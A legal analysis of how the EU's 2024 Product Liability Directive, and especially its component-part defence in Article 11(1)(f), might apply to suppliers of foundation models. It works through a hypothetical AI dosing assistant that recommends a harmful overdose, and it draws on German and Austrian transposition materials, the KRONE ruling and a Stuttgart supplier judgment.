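# The component-part defence in EU product liability law and the suppliers of foundation models

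## What does EU product liability law cover, and who can be liable?

Product liability law in the European Union gives people a right to compensation when a defective product injures them or damages their property. They can claim against the manufacturer, and in some situations against other firms in the supply chain, without having to show that anybody was careless. The rules date back to Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive). A directive is an EU law that each member state must turn into national law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) (the 2024 Directive) replaces the 1985 Directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 text left it uncertain whether software was a product, and it had not kept up with AI, global supply chains or the refurbishing trade. Injured people also found it hard to win compensation, partly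 because the company that made a complex product usually held the evidence about it.

The 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product in its own right, whether it is installed on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. It also excludes information as such, so bad advice in an e-book does not make the e-book a defective product.

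Many firms that sell AI products have not trained an AI model but build on a foundation model, a large model trained for many uses that others can adapt. The company that develops the model and makes it available is the model supplier, and the firm that builds a product on it and sells that product or puts it into use is the integrator. If the product injures someone, the integrator is the obvious defendant, but the maker of a defective component can also be liable, and a model supplier may be one. Under the component-part defence in Article 11(1)(f) of the 2024 Directive, a component maker is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defectiveness is attributable to the design of that product or to the instructions of that product's manufacturer. No court has yet decided whether the supplier of a foundation model can rely on this defence under the new rules.

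### How firms build on a foundation model

A foundation model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that the supplier sets by training the model on large amounts of text and other data. The model takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces text. If a user asks for the right dose of a blood thinner, the model generates an answer based on its training on texts that mention such doses, not on a rule that someone wrote, and the answer may be right, out of date or invented.

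A hypothetical small firm sells an assistant for people who manage their own medication at home. The patient enters body weight, recent test results and other medicines, and the assistant recommends the next dose. The firm built it on a large supplier's model and first put it on sale in the EU in 2027. The assistant recommends a dose several times too high to a patient, who takes it, suffers internal bleeding and spends weeks in hospital.

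The firm could have obtained the model in two ways. One is access over a network, where the model stays on the supplier's computers. The assistant sends each question there and receives an answer, and the supplier can change or withdraw the model at any time. The other is a download, where the firm receives a copy of the weights and runs it on machines it chooses. The supplier may publish a better version later, but it cannot change the firm's copy.

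Either way, the firm still has to adapt a general model to a narrow job. The cheapest way is to write instructions that the assistant's software sends to the model with every question, without showing them to the patient. The instructions tell the model to recommend doses only for four specified medicines, to ask about kidney disease first, and to refer the patient to a doctor if a test result falls outside a set range. Models usually follow such instructions, but not always.

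Document retrieval supplies facts that the model may lack. The firm's software searches a collection that the firm has chosen, such as current package leaflets, and adds the passages that best match the question to the model's input. A model connected to tools can also output a request to run a dose calculator or fetch a laboratory result. The firm's software carries out the request and returns the result to the model before it answers. None of these techniques changes the model's weights.

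Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training the finished model further on the firm's own examples, perhaps several thousand past dosing decisions by specialists. A firm that has downloaded the model can do this without the supplier. Some suppliers also sell fine-tuning as a service for models they host, and the altered model then stays on the supplier's computers.

A commercial product often combines several of these, and the wrong dose could have started in any of them, though the patient sees only the number on the screen. The model may have swapped milligrams and micrograms. The firm may have left kidney disease out of its instructions, included an outdated leaflet in its document collection, or bought a calculator that rounds badly. If the firm fine-tuned the model, a few wrong training examples could have caused the error.

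### Liability without fault

Under Article 10(1) of the 2024 Directive, the patient must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defectiveness caused the damage. In some situations courts must presume the defect or the causal link. The patient does not have to prove negligence, so an integrator that tested the assistant for a year and hired excellent pharmacists is still liable if the assistant was defective and no exemption applies. The legislators regarded liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The German government's bill to implement the Directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), gives the more practical reason that the manufacturer is usually the party best able to avoid defects.

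Fault-based claims remain available alongside strict product liability. The patient could also sue under section 823 and the following sections of the German Civil Code, but only if the manufacturer had breached a duty of care and was at fault, as the German government noted in its explanations to the bill.

Liability therefore depends heavily on whether the product is "defective", meaning that it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The test uses the expectations of the public at large rather than those of the particular patient. Because it concerns safety rather than usefulness, an assistant may be slow and clumsy without being defective.

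The court has to weigh all the circumstances, of which Article 7 of the 2024 Directive names nine. Several bear directly on the dosing assistant:

- Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, so the firm must reckon with a tired patient who types the wrong weight.
- The needs of the intended users count, and these users are ill and mostly have no medical training.
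- If a product can go on learning after its release, the effect of that ability counts as well. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that the behaviour causes.

That last sentence comes from the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding on their own. Two more recitals matter for AI products. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the integrator would not escape liability by telling patients to check every dose with a doctor. In the defendant's favour, a better product does not prove the earlier one defective, a rule that Article 7(3) repeats, so the patient cannot win merely by showing that the supplier's next model gives the correct dose.

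The 2024 Directive sets no tolerable error rate. No AI model answers correctly every time, so courts will have to decide how often, and how badly, a dosing assistant may err before it falls short of what the public is entitled to expect. If a product's whole purpose is to name a dose and it names one several times too high, the patient's case looks strong. The case would be less clear if a small deviation from the correct dose harmed an unusually sensitive person.

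### The damage that counts

Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6 of the 2024 Directive. The first is death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. The second is damage to property, except for the defective product itself, a product damaged by a defective component built into it, and property used exclusively for work. The third, which is new, is the destruction or corruption of data. Because the legislators feared too many lawsuits, they excluded files used for both private and work purposes, although a laptop used for both is covered. If the owner can restore the files from a back-up at no cost, there is not necessarily a loss to claim.

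Compensation covers all material losses that result from such damage. The injured patient could claim medical expenses, lost income and, where national law allows it, money for pain and suffering. Older limits on compensation disappear. Claimants in Austria no longer bear the first 500 euros of property damage themselves, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Germany, the overall ceiling on one manufacturer's liability for personal injury also disappears, according to the Bundesregierung. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim.

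### The possible defendants

Article 8 of the 2024 Directive lists the firms, or "economic operators", that an injured person may sue. The list is longer than the one in the 1985 Directive, mainly because so many products now come from manufacturers outside the EU.

| Defendant | Condition | In the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | The product is defective | The integrator; also a pharmacy chain that sells the assistant under its own brand |
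| Manufacturer of a component | The component is defective, entered the product within the product manufacturer's control, and made the product defective | The model supplier, if a model is a component |
| Importer, or the manufacturer's authorised representative | The manufacturer of the product or component is outside the EU | Perhaps an EU company that brings a foreign supplier's model onto the market |
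| Fulfilment service provider (warehousing, packing, dispatch) | As above, and the EU has neither an importer nor a representative | Nobody for an app; possibly a warehouse firm if the assistant comes on a device |
| Anyone who substantially modifies a product | The change happens outside the original manufacturer's control, and the modifier then supplies the product or puts it into service | Possibly an integrator that retrains the model |
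| Distributor | The claimant cannot identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month | A shop that sells the assistant |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, if consumers would take the platform, or a trader under its control, for the provider | An app store, in unusual cases |

Under the law, "manufacturer's control" exists when the manufacturer performs, authorises or consents to the integration of a component or a change to the product, and for as long as it can supply software updates. In the example, the condition for suing a component maker is easily met, because the integrator itself put the model into the assistant.

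The integrator is liable for the whole assistant, including any defect in a component it chose to build in, so it cannot defend itself against the patient's claim by blaming somebody else's model. The model supplier is liable as a component maker only if the model itself was defective and made the assistant defective. Where both are liable, the patient may claim the full sum from either, and Article 15 of the 2024 Directive prevents them from avoiding this liability through a contract or terms of use.

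The second defendant can matter a great deal to the patient, because a small firm with one product may have little insurance or have closed by the time the case comes to judgment. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover damages from anyone, but the 2024 Directive does not require them to.

The patient must sue within three years of the day he or she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defectiveness and the identity of the liable firm. A buyer of a dosing assistant may not know whose model it runs on, so this period could well begin later for the model supplier than for the integrator. The patient must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or within 25 years if the injury is slow to appear.

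### When the new rules apply

Read literally, neither the 1985 Directive nor the 2024 Directive covers a product that goes on sale on 9 December 2026. Article 2(1) of the 2024 Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service *after* that date, while under Article 21 the 1985 Directive continues to apply to products placed on the market or put into service *before* it. The German and Austrian drafts close this gap. The Bundesregierung proposed to keep the old German law for products marketed up to and including 8 December, and the Austrian draft, according to Januschewsky, applies the new regime to products marketed after 8 December.

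A product is placed on the market when it is first supplied on the EU market. That date is easy to establish for a kettle, because each one leaves the factory once, and for the dosing assistant, which was first sold in 2027. It is harder to establish for the assistant's underlying model if the model's supplier opened it to European customers in June 2026 and has updated it every few weeks since. On a strict reading, the model was first supplied in June, so as a product in its own right it stays under the 1985 Directive, where it is doubtful whether software counts as a product. One could answer that every named version is a new product with its own date.

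The recitals to the 2024 Directive support something in between. A substantially modified product counts as a new one, and if the modification comes through a software update or an AI system's continuous learning, the new product reaches the market when the change is made. What counts as substantial depends first on product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, an update must both change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the level of risk. Minor corrections would therefore not change the June date. A large upgrade might not change it either if the supplier had planned for it in its first risk assessment, which gives suppliers a reason to write broad assessments.

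It is also unsettled whether the model's own launch date matters when the claim concerns the assistant. A component maker is liable when its component makes a finished product defective, which suggests that the assistant's launch date of 2027 governs both defendants. A supplier could object that its liability would then depend on when customers it may never have heard of launched their products. The text permits either argument, but the first seems to fit its structure better.

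Continued control over a hosted model affects the date at which a court assesses the model's safety. If the manufacturer keeps control after release, the relevant date is when the product leaves that control. If the manufacturer still has control when the harm occurs, the relevant date is that of the harm, according to the German government's notes to its bill. A model that its supplier can still update must therefore meet the safety expectations of the day it injures someone. But Article 2(1) does not mention control, so this rule cannot by itself bring an older model under the new law.

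Member states had until 9 December 2026 to transpose the 2024 Directive, and with few exceptions their laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than its text. Germany met the deadline with its first full reform of product liability law since 1989. The government sent the bill to parliament in February 2026. The Bundestag scheduled the final vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported the law's adoption that week. The law appeared in the federal law gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky.

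Austria is late in transposing the Directive. Its justice ministry's draft for a wholly new act reached parliament only on 23 October 2026, and the consultation closed on 12 November. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found neither a government bill nor a vote on the parliament's website. He advised software firms to behave as though the new law were already in force. That is prudent, but directives bind states, so an Austrian patient could not simply invoke the Directive against a private company. Until parliament passes the new law, Austrian courts would have to apply the 1988 act and read it in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows.

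As of early December 2026, no court has ruled under the new rules, because they apply only to products that are not yet on the market. Under Article 19 of the 2024 Directive, member states will have to publish final judgments of their appeal and supreme courts, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database. The database will probably stay empty for some years, since an injury, a lawsuit and an appeal have to come first.

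## Is a foundation model a component in law?

A model supplier needs the component-part defence only if it would otherwise be liable. Article 8(1)(b) of the 2024 Directive makes a component's manufacturer liable if the component was defective, if it became part of a product or was connected to one within "the manufacturer's control", and if it made that product defective. The patient who took the wrong dose can therefore recover from the supplier only if all three conditions are met.

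It is fairly easy to show that a model is a component. Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", or any related service that forms part of a product or is inter-connected with it. A model's weights are intangible, and the dosing assistant cannot produce a dose without them. The definition does not require a component to be software, or even to be a product in its own right. In the notes to its bill, the Bundesregierung likewise held a component's maker liable even if the component alone would not count as a product.

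### Models and AI systems

A supplier could object that the legislators did not mean to class it as a manufacturer, because it provides only a model. Recital 13 gives AI systems as an example of software and classes "AI system providers" as manufacturers. It uses that term in the sense of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act distinguishes an AI system from a general-purpose AI model, its term for a foundation model. A model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. On this argument, the integrator is the AI system provider.

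Recital 13 does not support this, because it covers any "developer or producer of software" and uses the word "including" to introduce AI system providers as one example. The AI Act's recitals describe models as essential components of AI systems, which fits Article 8(1)(b) well.

The lack of a definition of software also doesn't help the supplier much. The German government saw the omission as leaving room for future technology. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag, Wendehorst (2026) wanted German lawmakers to make clear that software includes every "digital product" under the German Civil Code. That term covers both digital content and digital services, and she doubted that the EU legislators meant anything different by choosing another word. A file of model weights would easily fall within her definition.

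Press coverage assumed that model suppliers would be liable even before the Directive's final adoption. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) gave the example of a car that hits someone because of a model in its driving system. The model's maker would be liable alongside the carmaker, unless the model was non-commercial open-source software.

### Are weights "information"?

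Recital 13 also excludes information from the concept of a product, including the content of digital files and "the mere source code of software". Weights are not source code in the usual sense, because they are numbers produced by training rather than readable text written by programmers. But a supplier could still argue that the exclusion covers them, as a data file that does nothing until a program loads it.

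In *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, Wagner (2024) finds the exclusion of source code puzzling because all software runs on source code. In his view, the exclusion cannot apply once a firm distributes the software to the public, and it should cover only "pure information", a phrase from the European Commission's original proposal. Only the meaning of a file's contents, such as the advice in an e-book, would then fall outside the law. Weights determine what a computer does and have no meaning for a reader, and recital 13 addresses software because it can cause damage "through its execution".

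The nearest comparison in the Directive is a digital manufacturing file, the template that a 3D printer follows. It counts as a product because it contains the functional information that controls the machine. A supplier could argue that other data files fall outside the Directive, since the legislators named only this kind. But that argument would matter little for a model inside an integrator's product, because any intangible item can be a component.

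### *KRONE* and wrong advice

The objection that could most damage the patient's case concerns the model's output. In *KRONE* (C-65/20, 2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for pain. The column told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product under the 1985 Directive.

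Wagner (2026) applied this ruling to AI in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag. He concluded that if a chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice that makes someone ill, nobody is liable under product liability law. He conceded that the Court had relied heavily on the distinction between products and services, and that this argument is weaker now that the 2024 Directive covers some services. But recital 13 still excludes information. Wagner also thought the exclusion right in principle, because disputes about information often require a court to weigh free speech against a person's reputation or privacy, and the test for a defect is unsuited to that. In his 2024 article, he took the same view of a smartphone app that gives wrong advice on edible mushrooms.

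If this reasoning applies to the dosing assistant, the patient's claim fails against the integrator as well as the supplier. The component-part defence would then hardly matter for products that only give people answers.

Bertuzzi reported two possible replies. The first is that *KRONE* concerned a product, not a component, and that the product was much simpler than an AI model. This helps the patient little, because a component maker is liable only if the finished product is also defective, and the only thing wrong with the assistant may be that it displayed a wrong number. The second, stronger reply is that a model may be a "related service", like the traffic data in a navigation system. Traffic data is only information, yet recital 17 treats its continuous supply as part of the product. The same recital includes services that monitor a user's health. Recital 33 also mentions the smoke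 alarm, which protects people only by informing them of a fire.

The patient gains little by saying that the complaint is about the software rather than its answers, since the reader in *KRONE* also sued over the newspaper. A better distinction is between the content a product carries and the function it performs. The newspaper was sound apart from the words a person had written in its column. The assistant's function is to compute a number correctly from the patient's weight and test results. A blood glucose meter with a faulty display also does harm only through what its owner reads, but it would be odd to call that meter free of defects. Wagner's wording leaves some room for this distinction, because he described the excluded information as "communicative content".

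On this view the law covers the dosing assistant, but a general chatbot that discusses horseradish is a doubtful case. *KRONE* poses no problem if a model's output goes straight to an insulin pump or a car, because nobody has to read the output and act on it for the injury to occur. Harm that comes from a product's design rather than from any particular statement is harder to classify. Wendehorst's examples are the addiction, depression and suicidal thoughts that the design of online games or social media may cause, where liability can depend on whether the game or platform counts as a product or a service. All this remains open until a case reaches the Court of Justice.

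### Models that stay on the supplier's computers

A related service is a digital service whose absence would prevent a product from performing one or more of its functions. If the assistant sends every question to a model on the supplier's computers, it cannot recommend anything when the connection fails, so the supplier provides a related service. But cloud software is also a product. Wagner counted as products even programs that stay on their maker's computers and only process the customer's data. A hosted model can therefore be both software and a related service.

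Whether a model built into the integrator's assistant counts as a related service makes little difference, since it is a component either way. A supplier could still argue that Article 8 imposes liability on the "manufacturer" of a component, that nobody manufactures a service, and that Article 4(15) lists providers of related services separately from manufacturers. The German government and Wagner nevertheless consider the service provider liable as a component manufacturer. Recital 17 supports them, because it states the aim of extending liability without fault to these services. In the government's example, a navigation service suddenly fails, a self-driving car crashes as a result, and the carmaker and the service provider are both liable. The main product does not have to be a physical device. Wagner pointed out that a service connected only to software is now covered, and he was curious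 to see how far this would go.

Whether a model counts as software or as a mere service matters when the integrator has not chosen it. Suppose the assistant lets patients connect any model they like by entering their own access key. Under recital 18, an integrator does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands, so this connection is outside the integrator's control. Under recital 36, the patient can then claim against the component's maker only if the component is itself a product, which includes software but not mere services. If the integrator advertises a particular model as part of the assistant, however, the integrator has control even if the patient must set up the connection.

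Where the integrator built the model in, courts will probably not let the patient sue the supplier under Article 8(1)(a), as the manufacturer of a defective product, on the ground that the model is a product in its own right. The component-part defence is not available against such a claim, and almost every component, from a brake pad to a battery, is a product in its own right. If claimants could always take this route, Article 8(1)(b) and the defence would have little purpose.

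### A defect in the model itself

The model inside an unsafe assistant is not necessarily defective. Article 7 defines defectiveness only for products, so courts will have to apply its test to components. Wagner questioned whether the idea of a defect can be applied to services generally. A foundation model poses a further problem because it has no single purpose against which to measure its safety.

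Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argued that a model's provider is generally not liable for risks that arise solely from the context in which others use the model. Their exceptions included failure to supply adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations. In their view, liability depends on what the provider could foresee and on the scope of the model's design. They noted that the same model may produce a humorous birthday poem or medical guidance, and that the medical guidance has far more serious consequences.

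However, foreseeability may not help a supplier much. A large supplier could hardly claim that it did not foresee medical questions, and warnings alone would not make a defective model safe. A better argument would be that the model was safe enough for a component that another firm would test and restrict before selling it to patients.

### Whose control, and what cause?

Lawyers disagree about which manufacturer's control Article 8(1)(b) refers to. Wagner took it to be the component maker's. On his reading, a service provider is not liable if a manufacturer or user connects a product to its service without the provider's consent. The German government took it to be that of the finished product's manufacturer. The test in section 4 of its bill is therefore whether that manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to someone else doing so.

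The text supports the German government's position. Article 4(5) defines control by what "the manufacturer of a product" does or permits, and recital 36 also refers to the manufacturer of the product that receives the component. But the definition is not well drafted, and Wendehorst called it one of the Directive's weak points. Industry has attacked the concept of control itself. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told Bertuzzi that it ignores that customers deploy software in various ways and that its features depend on how they use it.

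For most models both readings lead to the same result, because suppliers sell access to their models or license them for integration. The results differ if the supplier's terms forbid medical use and the integrator builds a dosing assistant anyway. On Wagner's reading, the supplier could argue that it never consented to this integration. On the German government's reading, the ban is irrelevant at this stage because the integrator itself put the model in. The government's reading seems preferable, because otherwise a supplier could avoid liability to patients by adding a sentence to its terms of use, which would fit badly with the rule that contracts cannot limit that liability. If the model's weights were stolen, a supplier that proves it never placed the model on the market has a separate exemption under Article 11(1)(a).

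The model's defect must also have made the assistant defective. This condition is met if the model swaps milligrams and micrograms and nothing in the assistant catches the error. It is not met if the integrator's dose calculator rounds badly and the model merely passes on the result. Many real cases will fall between these two because, as Hacker and Holweg stressed, every output results from both the underlying model and the customer's adaptations. Article 8(1)(b) does not require the model to be the only cause.

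### Free and open-source models

A supplier that gives its model away may fall outside the 2024 Directive, because Article 2(2) exempts non-commercial open-source software. Under recital 14, the source code of such software is openly available, and its licence allows anyone to run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. If an integrator builds an exempt model into a commercial product, the integrator alone is liable for the model's defects, so the model's developer needs no defence.

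It is uncertain how many foundation models meet this description. Suppliers of open-weight models publish the weights but often withhold the training data and training code, and the Directive does not settle whether weights alone count as openly shared source code. Some licences are also an obstacle because they forbid certain uses or exclude large competitors, and so do not give these freedoms to "anyone". A supplier that has argued that its weights are not software would also struggle to claim an exemption for software.

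The release must also be non-commercial. Recital 14 settles some cases:

- Uploading a model to an open repository is not in itself commercial, and in principle neither is supply by a non-profit organisation. A university that simply publishes its weights is therefore likely to be exempt.
- Supply for a price is commercial, so a company that charges businesses for a licence is covered.
- Supply in exchange for personal data is commercial too, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that makes users register and then sends them advertising is therefore covered.

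The difficult case is a company that charges nothing for the weights but earns money from a hosted version of the same model, from technical support or from cloud computing. Recital 14 does not mention this business model, and the notes to the German bill only repeat the recital's criteria. The supplier can argue that the exemption exists so as not to hamper research and innovation, and that the recital gives only two examples of commercial supply, payment and personal data. But a product can reach the market "free of charge" in the course of a commercial activity. Recital 26 gives the example of products supplied in a sponsoring campaign, and a free model that attracts customers to a paid service looks much the same. Wagner saw the exemption as a privilege for private developers, such as people who contribute to open-source projects in their leisure time, and not for a type of software.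 The stronger arguments therefore favour treating such releases as commercial.

Article 2(2) exempts software "developed or supplied" non-commercially, but whether a model is exempt seems to depend on how the particular firm supplies it, not on why it was first developed. Read literally, the word "or" would exempt a model that a university developed for research and a company later sold. That cannot be right, because recital 14 applies the Directive whenever someone supplies the software for a price.

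A firm that sells somebody else's open-source model does not share the developer's exemption. According to Wagner, a business that distributes open-source software for profit is liable for the open-source parts as well as its own. If a cloud company sells access to a university's model and the integrator builds its assistant on that service, the patient could probably sue the cloud company as the component's maker, but not the university, which is exempt.

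### When the supplier makes the whole product

A supplier that offers its own chatbot is the manufacturer of a finished product. Because it supplies both the model and the interface, it is an AI system provider in the sense of recital 13, and its liability follows from Article 8(1)(a). It cannot use the component-part defence. If the chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose, the supplier's best argument is probably *KRONE*, since Wagner had such products in mind and named ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini. A supplier can therefore be a component maker in one patient's case and the manufacturer of the whole product in another's, even if both cases involve the same model.

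A supplier can also become the manufacturer of a product that it did not build. Under Article 4(10)(b), anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it counts as its manufacturer. The Bundesregierung noted that allowing somebody else to add the name or trademark is enough. If the integrator sells its dosing assistant under the supplier's brand with the supplier's permission, the patient can treat the supplier as the manufacturer of the whole assistant.

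A label such as "powered by [supplier]" is less clear. It presents the supplier as the maker of a part, whereas Article 4(10)(b) requires it to appear as the maker of the product. The patient could cite recital 36, which justifies the rule partly by the impression that the named firm was "involved in the production process", and argue that the label gives that impression. But a tyre maker's name on a car's tyres gives the same impression, and few buyers would conclude that the tyre maker built the car.

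The supplier's position is weaker if the integrator builds the assistant on the supplier's platform. Hacker and Holweg described tools such as OpenAI's Custom GPT builder, which let a firm adapt a model with instructions and its own documents through a simple interface. The integrator might contribute a page of instructions and a folder of package leaflets. Patients would open the assistant in the supplier's app, under the supplier's name. A court could then hold the integrator liable because it developed the assistant, and the supplier because its name appears on the product.

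## What does the component-part defence say, and when does it succeed?

A model supplier that meets every condition of liability still owes the patient nothing if it proves the component-part defence. Under Article 11(1)(f) of the European Union's 2024 Directive, it can do this by showing that the dosing assistant's defectiveness is attributable either to the assistant's design or to instructions that the integrator gave the supplier. The Directive's recitals cover most of the other exemptions but do not explain this one, so lawyers have to work from its wording, the neighbouring articles and the 1985 rule that it replaces.

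### From Article 7(f) to Article 11(1)(f)

The exemption survived the reform, but the legislators rewrote most of it.

| | Article 7(f) of the 1985 Directive | Article 11(1)(f) of the 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The manufacturer of "a component" | The manufacturer of "a defective component", with a reference to Article 8(1)(b) |
| What the design or instructions must explain | "the defect" | "the defectiveness of the product" that contains the component |
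| How the component joined the product | "fitted" | "integrated" |
| Which instructions count | Those of the finished product's manufacturer, with no addressee named | Those that this manufacturer gave to the component's manufacturer |

The most important change is in the second row. Under the 1985 Directive, a component maker was a "producer" and was liable for a defect in its component. "The defect" in Article 7(f) therefore most naturally meant the component's defect, which the maker had to trace to someone else's design or instructions. Article 8(1)(b) now distinguishes a defect in the component from a defect that the component causes in the finished product, and the new exemption concerns only the latter. A supplier no longer has to explain why its model was defective, only why the assistant was. On paper this makes the defence easier, because the supplier could admit a fault in the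 model and still blame the assistant's design.

The new text narrows the defence to instructions given to the component maker. Under the old wording, a component maker could argue that "instructions" included those that the finished product's manufacturer gave to its customers. This argument fails under the new text, because a misleading user manual is not an instruction to the component maker. The German act of 1989 used the word *Anleitungen*, which can also mean user manuals. The German government's bill uses *Anweisungen* (directions) instead.

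### The design of the finished product

The defence is clearest with a physical product, such as an electric scooter that catches fire because its battery cells overheat. Another company made the cells and rated them for temperatures up to 45 °C, but the scooter's manufacturer mounted them beside the motor, where it gets much hotter. The battery's position is part of the scooter's design, and the cell maker had no say in it. In an expert opinion for the Bundestag, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, Schmidt-Kessel (2026) described both the product's design and its manufacturer's instructions as outside the component maker's sphere of risk.

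The Directive does not define "design". Wagner distinguishes design defects, which affect a whole series of products, from manufacturing defects, where a single unit departs from its maker's specification, and from failures to warn. If courts adopt this division, the exemption covers the decision to put every battery beside the motor, but not a worker crushing one battery during assembly or a missing warning about charging. The cell maker would rarely need the exemption in the last two cases, because cells that were sound on delivery did not make the scooter defective.

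"Design" could have a broader meaning in the defence. The German bill translates the word as *Design* in its list of product characteristics but as *Gestaltung* in the defence, and *Gestaltung* can refer to the whole arrangement of a product. The difference matters less for software, because all copies of a program are normally identical and so share the same faults. An integrator's choice of model, documents and safety checks would probably count as design under either meaning.

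### The manufacturer's instructions

The instructions limb rarely helps the supplier of a foundation model, because the supplier usually trains the model before it knows which firms will build on it, so their instructions cannot have shaped the model. An integrator may give instructions later, for example by asking the supplier to switch off a filter that would have blocked dose recommendations. If the assistant is dangerous because the filter is off, the supplier can rely on that request.

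The written instructions that the integrator's software sends to the model with every question are hard to count as instructions under the defence, because the new wording names the component's manufacturer as the recipient. They may reach the supplier's computers, but they concern how the model should answer, not how the supplier should make or provide it. The supplier loses little by this, because the same text is part of the assistant's design, which the defence also covers.

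This limb of the defence is useful when an integrator commissions a custom model. The integrator might choose the training data, insist on a model small enough to run on a phone, or require the model always to name a dose and never refer the patient to a doctor. If a patient then receives a dangerous dose because the model could not decline to answer, the supplier can argue that the integrator's instructions caused the defect. A general request for "accurate dosing advice" would not be enough, because it leaves the supplier to decide how to achieve that accuracy.

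A dispute between a carmaker and its supplier suggests how specific an instruction must be, although the court decided it under contract law. *Haftungsrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit für Kundenvorgaben aus Sicht eines Automotivezulieferers* (2025), a briefing by the German law firm reuschlaw, summarises the Stuttgart regional court's judgment of 9 October 2019 (10 O 193/13). The carmaker had ordered a plastic coolant outlet and supplied a drawing from a competitor's earlier development work. The drawing prescribed a flange with two holes. In many cars, coolant then leaked where the outlet met the cylinder head, and the engines were damaged.

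The carmaker claimed millions of euros. It argued that its drawing had not been final and that the supplier, which was responsible for development, should have found the weakness when it analysed the risks. The supplier replied that it had followed the drawing and that the carmaker had assembled the parts badly. An examination of damaged parts also found that one screw hole was not where the drawings placed it.

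The court found the outlet defective because it did not seal properly, but rejected the claim. It relied on section 645 of the German Civil Code, under which a customer bears the risk if its own instructions led to the defective work. The carmaker alone had chosen the two-hole flange and left the supplier no technical alternative. In reuschlaw's account, the misplaced hole did not change this result.

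The supplier would still have been liable if it had failed to warn the carmaker of a recognisable mistake, but the court found no such failure. The carmaker was highly expert and largely alone in knowing the car's overall design, and neither technical standards nor the state of the art clearly required a third hole. reuschlaw cautioned that the judgment gives suppliers no general exemption and that higher courts may disagree with it.

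Unlike an injured patient, the claimant in Stuttgart had written the specification itself. Even so, the requirement of a specific and binding order fits Article 11(1)(f) well, because the danger is hard to attribute to the order if the supplier could have met it with a safe model. reuschlaw also thought that a carmaker's choice of a sub-supplier could count as a binding instruction. By the same reasoning, an integrator that insists on training data from a particular company would be giving an instruction.

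The duty to warn is harder to carry over, because Article 11(1)(f) does not require the component maker to have warned anybody. Schmidt-Kessel raised the related question of whether the exemption still applies if the instruction itself leads to a breach of product safety rules. He thought that the German parliament could not settle this, because it depends on how the Directive is interpreted. The supplier could argue that, under the text, only the source of the product's defectiveness matters, and that the patient may still have a fault-based claim against a supplier that knowingly carried out an unlawful order. The patient could answer that the supplier was free to refuse the order, so the resulting danger was within its sphere of risk.

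### What is left for the defence to excuse?

The exemption seems at first to contradict the rule it limits, because taken literally it would never help anyone. If the cells did not make the scooter defective, Article 8(1)(b) does not apply and the cell maker needs no defence. If defective cells did make it defective, it is hard to see how that defectiveness can be attributable to the scooter's design instead.

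One solution is to read Article 11(1)(f) purely as a rule about the burden of proof. Article 10(1), which lists what the claimant must prove, does not mention the link between a component's defect and the product's. On this reading, Article 11(1)(f) fills the gap by making the component maker prove that the cause lay elsewhere, so the cell maker loses if nobody can find out why the scooter burned. The opening words of Article 11 support part of this reading, since a defendant must "prove" any exemption it relies on.

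But the exemption refers to the manufacturer of a defective component under Article 8(1)(b), which suggests that that article's conditions have already been met. It would also be odd for a mere rule of proof to mention only design and instructions, because a battery cell maker that traces a fire to another supplier's faulty charger has an equally good answer to the claim. As Wagner noted, component makers are not liable for defects that other makers' components cause.

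A second possibility is that the exemption protects the maker of a sound part that does not suit the finished product. The cells beside the motor, for example, met their specification and would have been safe almost anywhere else. A court could still find that such a cell is a "defective component" for that use because, under Article 7, safety depends partly on reasonably foreseeable use, and a cell maker may well foresee that somebody will mount its cells in a hot place. The exemption would then excuse the cell maker, because the danger arose from the scooter manufacturer's decision. If the use was not foreseeable, the cells are unlikely to be defective and the exemption is unnecessary.

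On this view, the defence matters most for uses that are unsuitable but foreseeable. Schmidt-Kessel also left open a similar question, whether the exemption applies when a component's reasonably foreseeable effects on the product make the product defective. Claimants can cite Wagner, who says component makers are liable for defects in their own part, "including its interaction with the final product". The battery maker is plainly responsible for a battery connector that short-circuits in ordinary scooters. Heat from a badly placed motor also involves an interaction, but one that the scooter's manufacturer created.

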